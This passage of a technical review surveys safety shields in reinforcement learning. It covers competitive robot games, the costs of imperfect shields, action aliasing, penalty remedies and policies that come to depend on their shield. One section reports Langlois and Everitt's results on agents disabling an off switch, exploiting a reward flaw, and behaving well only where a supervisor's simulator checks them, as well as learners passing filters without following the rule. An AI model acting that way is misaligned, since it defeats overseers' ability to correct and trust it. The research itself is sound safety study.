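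These shields rely on learned approximations, so the experiments show that the theorem's conclusion can hold even when its main assumption holds only roughly. The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy, which took 100,000 to 150,000 steps. They exclude the training of the fallback, which took another two million steps in the simulator.

### Shields in competitive games

An opponent can look for weaknesses that the shield creates. If a robot's shield always makes it back away from a possible collision, an opponent could drive it around the field by charging at it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the theorem to two-player zero-sum games in which a player who breaks a safety rule loses immediately.

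In such a game, the natural goal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. A policy's exploitability is the gap between what perfect play would guarantee and what the policy earns against its worst-case opponent, and it is zero at an equilibrium. Wu and colleagues proved that if both players have perfect shields, an equilibrium of the shielded game is also an equilibrium of the original game among safe policies. This is because a perfect shield allows every action of a safe policy. If a player could gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game, they could make the same gain in the shielded game, so the pair would not be an equilibrium there.

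The theorem doesn't cover opponents that are willing to risk their own defeat, since they have options that no safe policy has.

Wu and colleagues tested their method, Safety to Competence (S2C), with four-legged robots on a field 5.2 metres long and 3 metres wide. In the symmetric version of the game, each robot tries to reach the other's touchdown line first. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses immediately. The robot that was closing in faster is at fault for a collision. In the asymmetric version, one robot attacks a line and the other defends it until time runs out. S2C first trains a shield against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail. It then trains the playing policy behind this shield and keeps the shield on during matches.

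The eight baselines are four training methods, each tested without a shield and with S2C's shield added after training. Early termination ends an episode at a violation, a reward penalty subtracts points for it, and CPO and a Lagrangian method are designed to keep violations within a limit. The table gives the percentage of games that each policy won and the percentage it finished without a violation. Each row covers 31,200 simulated games.

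| Method | Symmetric: won | Symmetric: safe | Asymmetric: won | Asymmetric: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 87.9 |
| Early termination | 56.0 | 84.2 | 68.1 | 69.7 |
| Early termination, shield added | 51.3 | 87.6 | 46.0 | 69.1 |
| Reward penalty | 52.8 | 75.9 | 51.4 | 68.9 |
| Reward penalty, shield added | 53.5 | 89.2 | 41.6 | 76.6 |
| CPO | 37.6 | 65.3 | 22.3 | 46.9 |
| CPO, shield added | 40.5 | 84.3 | 30.6 | 71.4 |
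| Lagrangian | 37.2 | 69.1 | 63.0 | 67.6 |
| Lagrangian, shield added | 44.6 | 91.5 | 49.5 | 75.7 |

S2C won most often in both versions. In the symmetric game, its strongest opponent's win rate against it exceeded that opponent's loss rate by only 11 percentage points, compared with 54 to 75 points for the baselines. The pool of opponents included unshielded policies, so S2C held up against some reckless play that the theorem excludes. But the measure covers only the nine methods in the pool, and an opponent built specifically to beat S2C might have beaten it by a wider margin.

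In the asymmetric game, adding a shield after training lowered the win rate of three of the four methods. Early termination's win rate fell from 68.1% to 46.0%, and it became no safer. These policies had trained without corrections, so they kept proposing actions that the shield then overrode. Control engineers have seen the same problem in other systems, where a controller that doesn't account for its shield can oscillate, an effect called chattering. S2C's policy had trained with the shield's corrections throughout and had learned tactics that rarely triggered them. So the performance lost to an added shield here came mostly from the mismatch between training and use, and less from the shield's limits on the robot's movements.

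Even with its shield, the S2C robot broke a rule in about one game in ten. Wu and colleagues leave open how much exploitability an imperfect shield can introduce. They also ran ten trials in each role with a real robot against a human. The S2C robot scored in seven of its ten attacks and defended successfully in seven of its ten defensive trials. The early-termination robot succeeded in five attacks and six defences. With ten trials per role, differences of one or two could easily be chance. CPO's defender committed no violations in ten trials, but it never stopped the human.

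### What an imperfect shield costs

Most real shields block some safe actions because they allow only actions that they can prove safe. A car that needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second can safely drive at that speed with 40 metres of clear road ahead. If the shield's calculation uses a braking rate of 4 metres per second every second instead of 5, to allow for worn tyres, it limits the car to $\sqrt{2 \times 4 \times 40} = 17.9$ metres per second. On good tyres, the car is then about 11% slower than it needs to be. Learning cannot recover the difference, and a sufficiently cautious shield would prevent the car from driving at all.

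Shields can also interfere with learning. An agent improves by comparing what it did with what happened next, but a shield can replace the action its policy chose. Suppose a drone's policy proposes full thrust, the shield substitutes half thrust, and the drone earns a good reward. The training program could record that full thrust earned the reward, although it did so only because the shield intervened. It could record half thrust, which is what the drone did, although its policy might almost never have chosen it. Or it could record full thrust and subtract a penalty for the intervention.

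Krasowski and colleagues compared these options in 2022, in the first benchmark to include masking, replacement and projection. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to stabilise a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, that moved in only two dimensions. They used five learning algorithms, with ten training runs each. In the main comparison, replacement used a random safe action. None of the shielded agents broke the safety rule.

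The table shows the quadrotor's average reward over 30 test flights for three of the algorithms: proximal policy optimization (PPO) with continuous actions, PPO with a fixed list of actions, and TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient). Rewards closer to zero are better. The percentages are the share of steps at which the shield changed the action.

| Algorithm | No shield | Masking | Replacement | Projection | Replacement with penalty | Projection with penalty |
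|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.39 (23%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.33 (44%) |
| PPO, discrete | −0.11 | −0.25 | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.24 (2%) |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.16 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.22 (26%) |

The shield greatly improved performance for two of the three. Without it, their policies had failed to learn the task and had violation rates of about 95%. The shield held the drone in a region where a policy could learn to fly it. The exception, discrete PPO, learned to fly well and safely without a shield, and its reward fell from −0.11 to −0.34 behind a projection. A shield therefore seems most likely to reduce reward where the agent would have learned to act safely and well without one.

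Replacement did better than projection on average over the five algorithms, although it changes the proposed action more. One likely reason, which Krasowski and colleagues noticed, is that projection leaves the drone at the edge of what is safe, so it has fewer safe actions at the next step and hardly any after a few unsafe proposals in a row. Replacement with a random safe action usually leaves it further inside. They suggested projecting to a point inside the permitted set, with a margin that the agent could learn. Masking was also limited with continuous actions, because their version could describe the safe actions only as a box centred on the middle of the full range.

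Averaged over all five algorithms, training with a penalty for interventions gave the highest rewards and the fewest interventions, even when the penalty was constant. The table shows that the penalty helped discrete PPO a great deal but made almost no difference to TD3.

Recording the executed action instead of the proposed one helped agents trained with projection but harmed those trained with replacement. It was especially bad for PPO, an on-policy algorithm whose calculations assume that the recorded actions came from the current policy. With continuous PPO and random replacement, recording the executed actions produced a policy that needed correcting at 86% of steps, compared with 23% when recording the proposed actions.

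### Action aliasing

Projection can also turn different proposed actions into the same permitted action, a problem called action aliasing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses it mathematically. If the shield limits the first coordinate of an action to at most 2, the proposals (3, 1), (5, 1) and (50, 1) all become (2, 1) and earn the same reward. The agent gets no sign that (3, 1) was much closer to being permitted than (50, 1).

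In general, all proposals along the outward perpendicular at a boundary point project onto that point. At a corner, projection merges a wider range of proposals. If the first coordinate is limited to 2 and the second to 1, every proposal that exceeds both limits becomes (2, 1).

Aliasing matters because of the way many agents learn continuous actions. An actor-critic algorithm trains two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates $q(x,u)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $u$ in state $x$. To improve the actor, the algorithm finds the direction in which a small change to the action would raise the critic's estimate, and adjusts the actor's weights $\theta$ to move the action that way. For a deterministic policy $u = \pi(x)$, which always gives the same action in the same state, the update follows the gradient

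$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi(x)\; \nabla_u q(x,u)\big],$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward. The factor $\nabla_u q$ is the slope of the critic's estimate. Beyond the boundary, an accurate critic gives (3, 1), (5, 1) and (50, 1) the same value, so the slope in the first coordinate is zero. Whatever the actor proposes out there, the update has no component that would lead it back.

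This does no harm if (2, 1) is the best safe action. But suppose the value of an executed action $u' = (u'_1, u'_2)$ is $-(u'_1)^2 - (u'_2 - 1)^2$, so that the best action is (0, 1). If the actor proposes (5, 3), the agent executes (2, 3). Following the critic's slope, the actor gradually lowers the second coordinate until it proposes (5, 1), but the first coordinate never changes. The agent then keeps executing (2, 1), which has a value of −4, although (0, 1) is safe and has a value of 0.

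Aliasing can stop a particular algorithm from finding the best policy that exists behind the shield. This doesn't contradict the theorem that an agent loses nothing behind a perfect shield, because the theorem is about how good that policy is, not whether an algorithm finds it. The convergence result applies only to algorithms that have their own convergence guarantee and explore enough.

### Shielding the environment or the policy

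When connecting a projection to a learning algorithm, a designer can treat the shield as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy. In the first case, the agent learns about the shield only through its effects, just as it learns about friction or wind, and the learning algorithm needs no changes. In the second, the critic evaluates only the actions the agent executes, and the algorithm calculates how each executed action depends on the proposed one.

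If $u'$ is the projected action, the second approach uses the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi(x)\; D\; \nabla_{u'} q(x,u')\big], \qquad D = \frac{\partial u'}{\partial u}.$$

The matrix $D$ describes how the executed action moves when the proposal moves a little. For a single linear limit $a^{\top}u' + b \ge 0$, differentiating the closed-form projection gives

$$D = I - \frac{aa^{\top}}{\|a\|^2}$$

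whenever the proposal breaks the limit. This is the same kind of matrix that removes one direction from a weight update. For the limit on the first coordinate, it is

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$D$ has rank 1 instead of 2, meaning that it lets through only one independent direction. In the example, the critic's slope at (2, 1) is (−4, 0), which correctly points towards lowering the first coordinate. Multiplying by $D$ turns this slope into (0, 0), so the actor stays where it is. At a corner where both limits apply, $D$ is zero and the actor receives no signal.

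When the values are exact, the two approaches give the same update. The environment version's value for a proposed action equals the policy version's value for the projected action, and the chain rule converts one gradient into the other. Markgraf and colleagues also proved that the best achievable reward is the same in both.

The two versions differ in practice because the critic makes errors. It is a neural network fitting a smooth surface to limited data, so its estimate beyond the boundary is seldom perfectly flat. Any remaining slope can move the actor back towards the permitted set, although it could also point the wrong way. When the shield is part of the policy, the algorithm calculates $D$ exactly, so the same direction is missing from every update. Aliasing therefore does more damage in the policy version, even though that version gives the learning algorithm more accurate information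 about the shield.

For many algorithms with stochastic policies, which draw each action from a probability distribution, the choice makes no difference. An example is advantage actor-critic (A2C), which follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{A}_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(u_t \mid x_t)\big].$$

It makes a proposal more likely if the estimated advantage $\hat{A}_t$ is positive, meaning that things went better than expected, and less likely if it is negative. A2C calculates the advantage as a weighted sum of the errors

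$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\, v(x_{t+1}) - v(x_t)$$

at the current and later steps, where $v$ is the critic's estimate of the value of a state. These errors depend on rewards and states, and those are the same whether the program attributes them to the proposal or to the executed action. The remaining factor might seem to differ, because a projected distribution piles up probability on the boundary and usually has no convenient formula. But Gros, Zanon and Bemporad showed in 2020 that an algorithm can use the probability of the original proposal and still get the right gradient on average. From the same starting point, then, both versions of A2C make identical updates throughout training. They also share the aliasing problem, since (3, 1) and (50, 1) still lead to the same advantage.

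### Restoring the missing signal

If the shield is part of the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward at each intervention:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r - w\,\|u - u'\|^2.$$

With a weight $w$ of 1, the proposals (3, 1), (5, 1) and (50, 1) receive penalties of 1, 9 and 2,304 points. The critic's estimate again rises towards the boundary, so the actor can learn to propose actions closer to it. Unlike a penalty for breaking a safety rule, this one isn't needed for safety, because the shield has already prevented the violation.

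The same penalty doesn't work if the shield is part of the policy, because $D$ would still remove the direction that matters. Instead, designers can bypass the critic and add $w\|u - u'\|^2$ directly to the actor's loss. This per-sample term pulls each unsafe proposal towards the boundary, but the pull vanishes once the proposal is safe, so it can't lead the actor any further inside. It also doesn't account for later steps.

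Markgraf and colleagues proposed a third remedy, a penalty critic. This is a second critic network that estimates $q_{\text{pen}}(x,u)$, the discounted total of present and future penalties after the proposal $u$. The actor's gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi(x)\; D\; \nabla_{u'} q(x,u')\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi(x)\; \nabla_u q_{\text{pen}}(x,u)\big].$$

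The new term doesn't contain $D$, so the projection can't cancel it. It can also move the actor's proposals into the interior of the permitted set. An action on the boundary incurs no penalty now but may lead to a state where the next proposal needs correcting, and the penalty critic's estimate includes that later penalty.

Markgraf and colleagues ran experiments on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point around obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. For each method, they trained seven agents and tested each one on ten random starting conditions. They tried four penalty weights from 0.1 to 2. The table shows the average total reward with TD3, which has a deterministic policy, using the best weight for each remedy. Rewards closer to zero are better.

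| Task | Shield in environment | With reward penalty | Shield in policy | With per-sample loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the shield in the policy was clearly worse on three of the four tasks, partly because several training runs never converged. Both remedies designed for that version helped on every task. According to statistical tests, at least one of them matched or outperformed the environment version with a penalty on each task.

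The penalty critic outperformed the per-sample loss on three tasks but did worse on navigation. This difference fits the theory. A balanced pendulum or a level quadrotor is well inside the safe region, so it helps to move past the boundary into the interior. In the navigation task, an obstacle always stood between the start and the goal, and the shortest safe path ran close past it. The best action was therefore usually on the boundary, which is also where the per-sample loss moves actions.

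Two things weaken the comparison. The scores vary widely, with standard deviations of around 20 points on the navigation task. Each remedy was also tried with four weights, which gave it four chances to do well, while the unmodified versions had only one. Even with that advantage, the reward penalty did not improve on the plain environment version for the pendulum or the building.

The building example also shows that fewer interventions don't necessarily mean better performance. With no penalty, the shield changed about 17 actions per test on average. With a penalty weight of 1, it changed none, but the average reward fell from −16.1 to −23.1. The agent had learned to stay well away from the limits, which reduced comfort or raised electricity costs.

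Training also took between 3 and 12 times as long with the shield in the policy as with it in the environment, because the program had to solve an optimisation problem for each projection and then differentiate the solution. Navigation had the smallest increase, at about 3.6 times, since its shield only had to check whether an action lay in a given set. The quadrotor and the building took about 12 times as long because their shields had to fit a whole set of possible next states inside the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues recommend the plain environment version as a strong starting point, especially where a good penalty weight is hard to find, and the improved policy version where the extra reward is worth the computing time.

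With A2C, where the placement doesn't matter, aliasing could be severe. On the pendulum, the unmodified agent averaged 170 corrections per test and scored −177. A reward penalty with a weight of 0.5 cut the corrections to about 0.5 and raised the score to −25, but with a weight of 2 the score was −156. A per-sample loss applied to the mean of the policy's distribution raised the score to −7. On the navigation task, every remedy made A2C worse. The unmodified agent scored −19 with 57 corrections, while a reward penalty with a weight of 1 lowered the score to −50 and raised the corrections to 100.

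## Do learners come to exploit the boundary or depend on it?

Suppose a shield stops a delivery drone from flying across a crowded square. If the drone keeps learning with the shield in place, it may ignore the corrections and propose the same crossing on every trip. It may find a way to avoid them, for example by approaching from a side where the shield's camera can't see the square. Or it may come to rely on them and never learn to keep away from people, because its unsafe proposals never have bad results. The outcome depends largely on the learning algorithm and on which actions the training program records.

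### What a learning rule takes into account

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, define a modified-action Markov decision process by adding a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ to the usual Markov decision process. The function gives the probability that the agent executes action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. Without a shield, this probability is $\pi(a \mid s)$. With masking, it is zero for forbidden actions and a rescaled $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the others. Because the function can depend on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who tests the policy elsewhere before letting it act. It also covers unwanted changes to actions, such as those caused by a damaged motor.

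Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table with an estimated value $Q(s,a)$ for every action in every state. After each step it makes the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big],$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $\alpha$ the step size. In Langlois and Everitt's version, $a$ is the action that the agent executed. If the shield turned "north" into "east", the program updates the entry for "east", which correctly describes what going east leads to. The maximum then covers every action in the next state, including those that a shield would block there. So the shield has no influence on the values that the table settles on, and the agent ends up with the policy that would be best if nothing ever modified its actions.

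The proof requires the agent to execute every action in every state repeatedly during training. Occasional interruptions still allow this, but a strict shield doesn't. If the drone never crosses the square, its table gets no data about crossing, so that entry keeps its initial value.

Sarsa, a related algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of one particular next action, $Q(s',a')$. If a shield may change that action, there are two ways to choose $a'$. Virtual Sarsa draws it from the policy, as if there were no shield, and converges to the same policy as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses the action the agent actually executed next. Its estimates therefore include the effect of future modifications, and it learns to avoid states where these would reduce its reward. But it picks its current action only by comparing table entries, which describe what each action does once executed, so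 it ignores the chance that the shield will change that action. In some tasks no policy satisfies Empirical Sarsa's equations, and then the convergence proof doesn't apply.

Evolution strategies don't use such a table. They try many variations of a whole policy and move towards the ones that received the most reward. Since that reward depends on what happened after the shield modified any actions, the search accounts for the shield completely.

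Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives to reduce the effect of modifications. An algorithm has an adversarial state incentive if it favours policies that bring about situations where the modifications are less restrictive, for example by disabling an off switch. It has an adversarial policy incentive if it favours policies whose own form avoids a modification at the current step, for example by looking harmless to an inspector. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa have neither incentive, Empirical Sarsa has only the state incentive, and direct reward maximisation has both. The word "adversarial" is a little misleading, because an agent also avoids modifications by proposing permitted actions, which is what designers want when the permitted set is right. The same sensitivity to modifications becomes a problem when the set has gaps.

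Langlois and Everitt credit an earlier version of the Q-learning result to Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Orseau and Armstrong studied interruptions in which a fixed policy temporarily takes over, and showed that Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa ignore them while ordinary Sarsa does not. Leike and colleagues later found the same contrast between Q-learning and Sarsa in experiments. They suspected that the contrast arose because Sarsa is on-policy, meaning that it learns about the policy it is currently following, while Q-learning is off-policy. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it is on-policy and still ignores modifications.

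### A supervisor with a simulator

Langlois and Everitt built a small task to show these differences. The agent first chooses whether to do a job in a simulator or in reality, and one time in ten the environment sends it to the other place. In either place it can complete the job as intended or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Completing the job earns 0 points in the simulator and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. The agent can also abort, which loses it 3 points. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulator. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor replaces the agent's action in reality with "abort".

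The table shows what each algorithm learned. In the simulator task, each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards are undiscounted and follow from the points above. The last two columns come from two other tasks.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulator | In reality | Average reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
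| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulator | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

Q-learning correctly learns that exploiting the flaw in reality earns 3 points when the agent gets to do it, so it values choosing reality at $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1 = 2.8$. But the supervisor intervenes every time, and the agent averages $0.9 \times (-3) + 0.1 \times 1 = -2.6$. Empirical Sarsa's estimates include those interventions, so it chooses the simulator, where nobody intervenes. It would have earned more by choosing reality and completing the job in both places, which averages 1.8. The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest reward. That policy behaves well in the simulator, where the supervisor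 checks it, and exploits the flaw in reality.

Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable here, although they earn the least reward, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. That helps only if someone looks at the interventions and corrects the reward, and the agent does no useful work until then.

Langlois and Everitt adapted the other two tasks from Leike and colleagues' grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky on the way for a small reward, but many of its later moves are then random. To make learning easier, they shrank the whisky grid and biased the random moves away from the goal. They trained each algorithm 15 times on each task.

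The algorithms that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, and the ones that avoided the whisky disabled the switch. Mathematically, the switch and the whisky both just replace the agent's chosen action with another, so an algorithm that ignores useful constraints also ignores harmful ones.

A designer can get the right behaviour in both tasks by deciding separately how to record each kind of change. If the program records the moves that the drunken agent intended, the whisky's effect becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. This works only if the change depends solely on the state and the policy's choice in that state. The usual way of training behind a shield also records proposed actions and treats the shield as part of the environment, so Q-learning is no longer indifferent to it. Q-learning learns how the shield responds and will favour states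 where the shield is less restrictive if they lead to more reward.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out that Langlois and Everitt's diagram can be read as if the agent observes a modification before it decides, and they redraw it to remove the ambiguity. They also show that different readings of such diagrams can lead to different conclusions about an agent's incentives, which weakens arguments that rest on diagrams alone. The convergence proofs don't use the diagrams, and the experiments agree with the proofs. A more practical limitation is that the proofs cover tabular algorithms, while most current systems use neural networks, which also estimate the values of actions they have never tried.

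A learner trained against an imperfect learned filter can also come to pass the filter without following the rule it is meant to enforce. Saunders and colleagues found this in work that Langlois and Everitt cite.

### Policies that need their shield

A policy that is optimal behind a shield can be unsafe without it. Because of action aliasing, the agent may have no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. The shield also keeps the agent away from dangerous situations, so the agent never practises getting out of them. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) nevertheless suggests that designers may discard a shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy.

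Researchers measure dependence by testing the same policy with the shield on and off. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, did this for 880 agents that learned to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft. They trained ten agents with different random seeds for each combination of task, algorithm and shield, and ran each finished policy 100 times.

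Some agents came to depend on the shield and others didn't. With the PPO algorithm and a shield that switches to a backup controller, agents docking in two dimensions succeeded in 92% of tests with the shield and 34% without it. When training included a small penalty for interventions, these figures were 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty succeeded in 89% of tests with the shield and 92% without it, so they didn't depend on it. The pendulum agents always succeeded with or without the shield. Even within a single configuration, whether an agent became dependent varied with the random seed. The docking penalty was 0.001 points per intervention, compared with 1 point for a successful docking, and Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of larger penalties for future work.

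Agents generally learned better with shields that switched to a backup controller at the last moment than with filters that made the smallest possible correction. Hamilton and colleagues think last-moment shields leave the agent more freedom to explore. Across all their experiments, though, the most reliable way to produce a policy that worked without a shield was to train without one and penalise violations.

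*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) reports much the same result for a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its colour first or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. At each junction, a probabilistic shield blocks any corridor whose collision risk over the next 15 steps is above a threshold, but always leaves the safest one open.

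The agent used deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, and trained for 270,000 steps. It received 10 points for an apple and 100 for a win, and lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. These rewards encouraged it to approach the other snake, where collisions are likely. Könighofer and colleagues trained it in four ways: without a shield, with a shield that blocked risks above 1%, and with two "informed" shields that also gave the agent −100 points for every action they blocked. They then tested each policy in 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield.

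| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Average reward without shield | Average reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78.1 | 96.0 |
| Shield, 1% threshold | 698 | 906 | 39.1 | 93.3 |
| Informed shield, 1% threshold | 776 | 919 | 60.3 | 97.5 |
| Informed shield, 50% threshold | 741 | 925 | 45.1 | 96.9 |

In tests without the shield, the agent trained without it won the most games. The penalty for blocked actions helped but closed less than half the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the informed agents had trouble learning the rule because the penalty was for actions that might lead to a collision later, not for the collision itself. The size of the penalty may also have misled them. With the 1% threshold, the agent lost 100 points for a corridor with a 2% risk, the same as for losing the game.

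They also tested a more cautious agent, which earned more for apples and nothing for cutting off its opponent. When tested without a shield, the versions trained with one again caused more collisions than the version trained without one, although the informed shield with the 1% threshold reduced collisions considerably.

The results seem to describe one trained policy per method, and Hamilton and colleagues found that the random seed can matter a lot. But the gap of 172 wins between the first two rows is large, and the same pattern appeared with both reward schemes.

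With the shield on, all four policies did about equally well, and the differences between them could well be due to chance. Adding a shield after training didn't hurt the agent trained without one, though it did hurt some of the robots in Wu and colleagues' touchdown game. The benefit of training with the shield came during training, when the shielded agents earned more reward.

### Removing the shield gradually

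Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, kept training agents after removing the shield. They used six grid-based tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In one, it must reach an exit while avoiding a faster robot. The main experiments used REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes the actions taken in an episode more likely if the episode went well.

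Some agents trained with a shield for 1,000 episodes and then lost the shield all at once. For others, the probability that the shield would act fell gradually from 1 to 0. These agents occasionally took a forbidden action and received the negative reward for it while the shield still blocked most forbidden actions. The table gives the number of violations across 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six tasks. An episode can contain at most one violation.

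| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Always | 0 | 0 |

With gradual removal, there were few violations during learning partly because the shield was still active for some of that time. The count after learning, five violations, is better evidence that the agents had learned the rule.

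Even when the shield was removed suddenly, agents remained safer than those that had never had one, the opposite of the Snake result. One likely reason is that Carr and colleagues' agents kept learning after the removal and could correct their mistakes, while the Snake policies were tested without further training. Another likely reason is that Carr and colleagues' tasks gave rewards so rarely that unshielded agents often failed to learn them. The shield kept agents alive long enough to find the goal, and they still benefited from that experience after the shield was removed.

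### Teaching the policy the shield's rule

Researchers have also tried to teach the policy the shield's rule, so that it can work without the shield from the start. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) combines a barrier-function filter with an extra reward term in training. The term subtracts points when a proposed action breaks the barrier condition, and more points the further the proposal is from the filter's corrected action. Yang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles in 1,000 random layouts.

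A policy trained with the filter but without the extra reward term succeeded in 98.8% of layouts with the filter on and only 38.7% with it off. A policy trained with neither did better without the filter, at 51.4%. A policy trained with both succeeded in 99.0% of layouts with the filter on and 92.7% with it off.

Most of this improvement came from the reward term. A policy trained with that term and no filter succeeded in 91.9% of layouts, and a difference of 0.8 percentage points over 1,000 layouts could easily be chance. The filter did prevent violations during training and speed up learning. It also seemed to help when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion in training. Without a runtime filter, the policy trained with both the filter and the reward term then succeeded in 91.7% of layouts, compared with 87.6% for the reward term alone. They also trained a humanoid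 robot with both, and it avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter.

Removing the filter has strong practical advantages for teams of robots. A joint filter needs every robot's position and proposed action, and the number of constraints grows with the square of the team's size. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, measured 16.9 milliseconds per decision for a joint filter with 20 robots, about a third of the time available. Their learned policy, which runs without the filter, needed 0.6 milliseconds per robot and no communication. But agents trained behind the filter with soft actor-critic collided in 98% of episodes once it was removed.

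Gadipudi and colleagues address the two causes of dependence separately. To avoid overvaluing unsafe proposals, their algorithm learns only from the safe actions that the robots executed. It makes up for the missing experience without requiring any robot to come close to a collision during training. It generates artificial near-collisions, runs the filter on each, and trains the policy to imitate the filter's output.

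They also prove how much the imitation can go wrong before robots collide. Let $h$ be the distance to an obstacle beyond a safety margin $\rho$, so that a collision means $h < -\rho$. The filter requires $h$ to fall no faster than $\alpha h$, where $\alpha$ is now the filter's gain and not a step size. Let $\nu$ be the amount by which the policy exceeds this rate. For robots that control their velocity directly and start with $h \ge 0$, the theorem states that if $\nu$ never exceeds some limit $\bar{\nu}$, then

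$$h \ge -\frac{\bar{\nu}}{\alpha}$$

at all times. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 per second and the margin is 10 centimetres. A policy that always approaches obstacles 5 centimetres per second faster than the filter allows will then use up at most 5 centimetres of the margin. At that point the filter would demand a retreat at 5 centimetres per second, so a policy with this error stands still. The errors therefore don't build up over time.

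In Gadipudi and colleagues' simulations, policies that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes with one or three robots, though the true rate could still be as high as about one in 600. Under the same conditions, the method from *CBF-RL* collided in up to 44% of episodes. Yang and colleagues had designed that method for single robots, and with only one robot it did nearly as well as Gadipudi and colleagues' method.

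The new policies also collided in 7% to 8% of episodes with three robots and four obstacles when they received information about the whole scene. A policy trained with three robots avoided collisions in teams of up to eight, but had collisions in some larger teams of up to twenty. The theoretical limit on collision probability assumes that the artificial training situations cover those the robots later meet, and a team of twenty may produce situations that three robots never do.

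### Keeping the shield for good

Many researchers regard dependence as harmless because they never intend to remove the shield. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) explicitly assume that it will stay in place. Oh and colleagues' theorem also keeps the same perfect shield on during training and use, and Wu and colleagues kept one shield throughout in the touchdown game. Tests with the shield on support this view too. Yang and colleagues' filter-only policy succeeded in 98.8% of layouts, and the dependent Snake agents won as often as the others.

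Even a shield that is never removed can make a policy that depends on it perform badly. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a shield that intervenes only at the last moment may cause chattering at the edge of the safe region. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained policies for a small real drone to follow a path while a safety filter corrected unsafe actions. A policy trained without the filter tracked the path poorly once the filter was added, while one trained with the filter and a penalty for corrections flew more smoothly and accurately. Training with the permanent shield therefore helps, and it helps more if the policy also learns to rely on the shield less.

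The other difficulty is that no shield works all the time. Könighofer and colleagues can't guarantee a maximum computing time for their shield, so they recommend it only where the agent can wait for the result. If a shield wrongly allows a dangerous action, the only protection left is whatever the policy has learned about danger, and a policy that depends on the shield may have learned very little.

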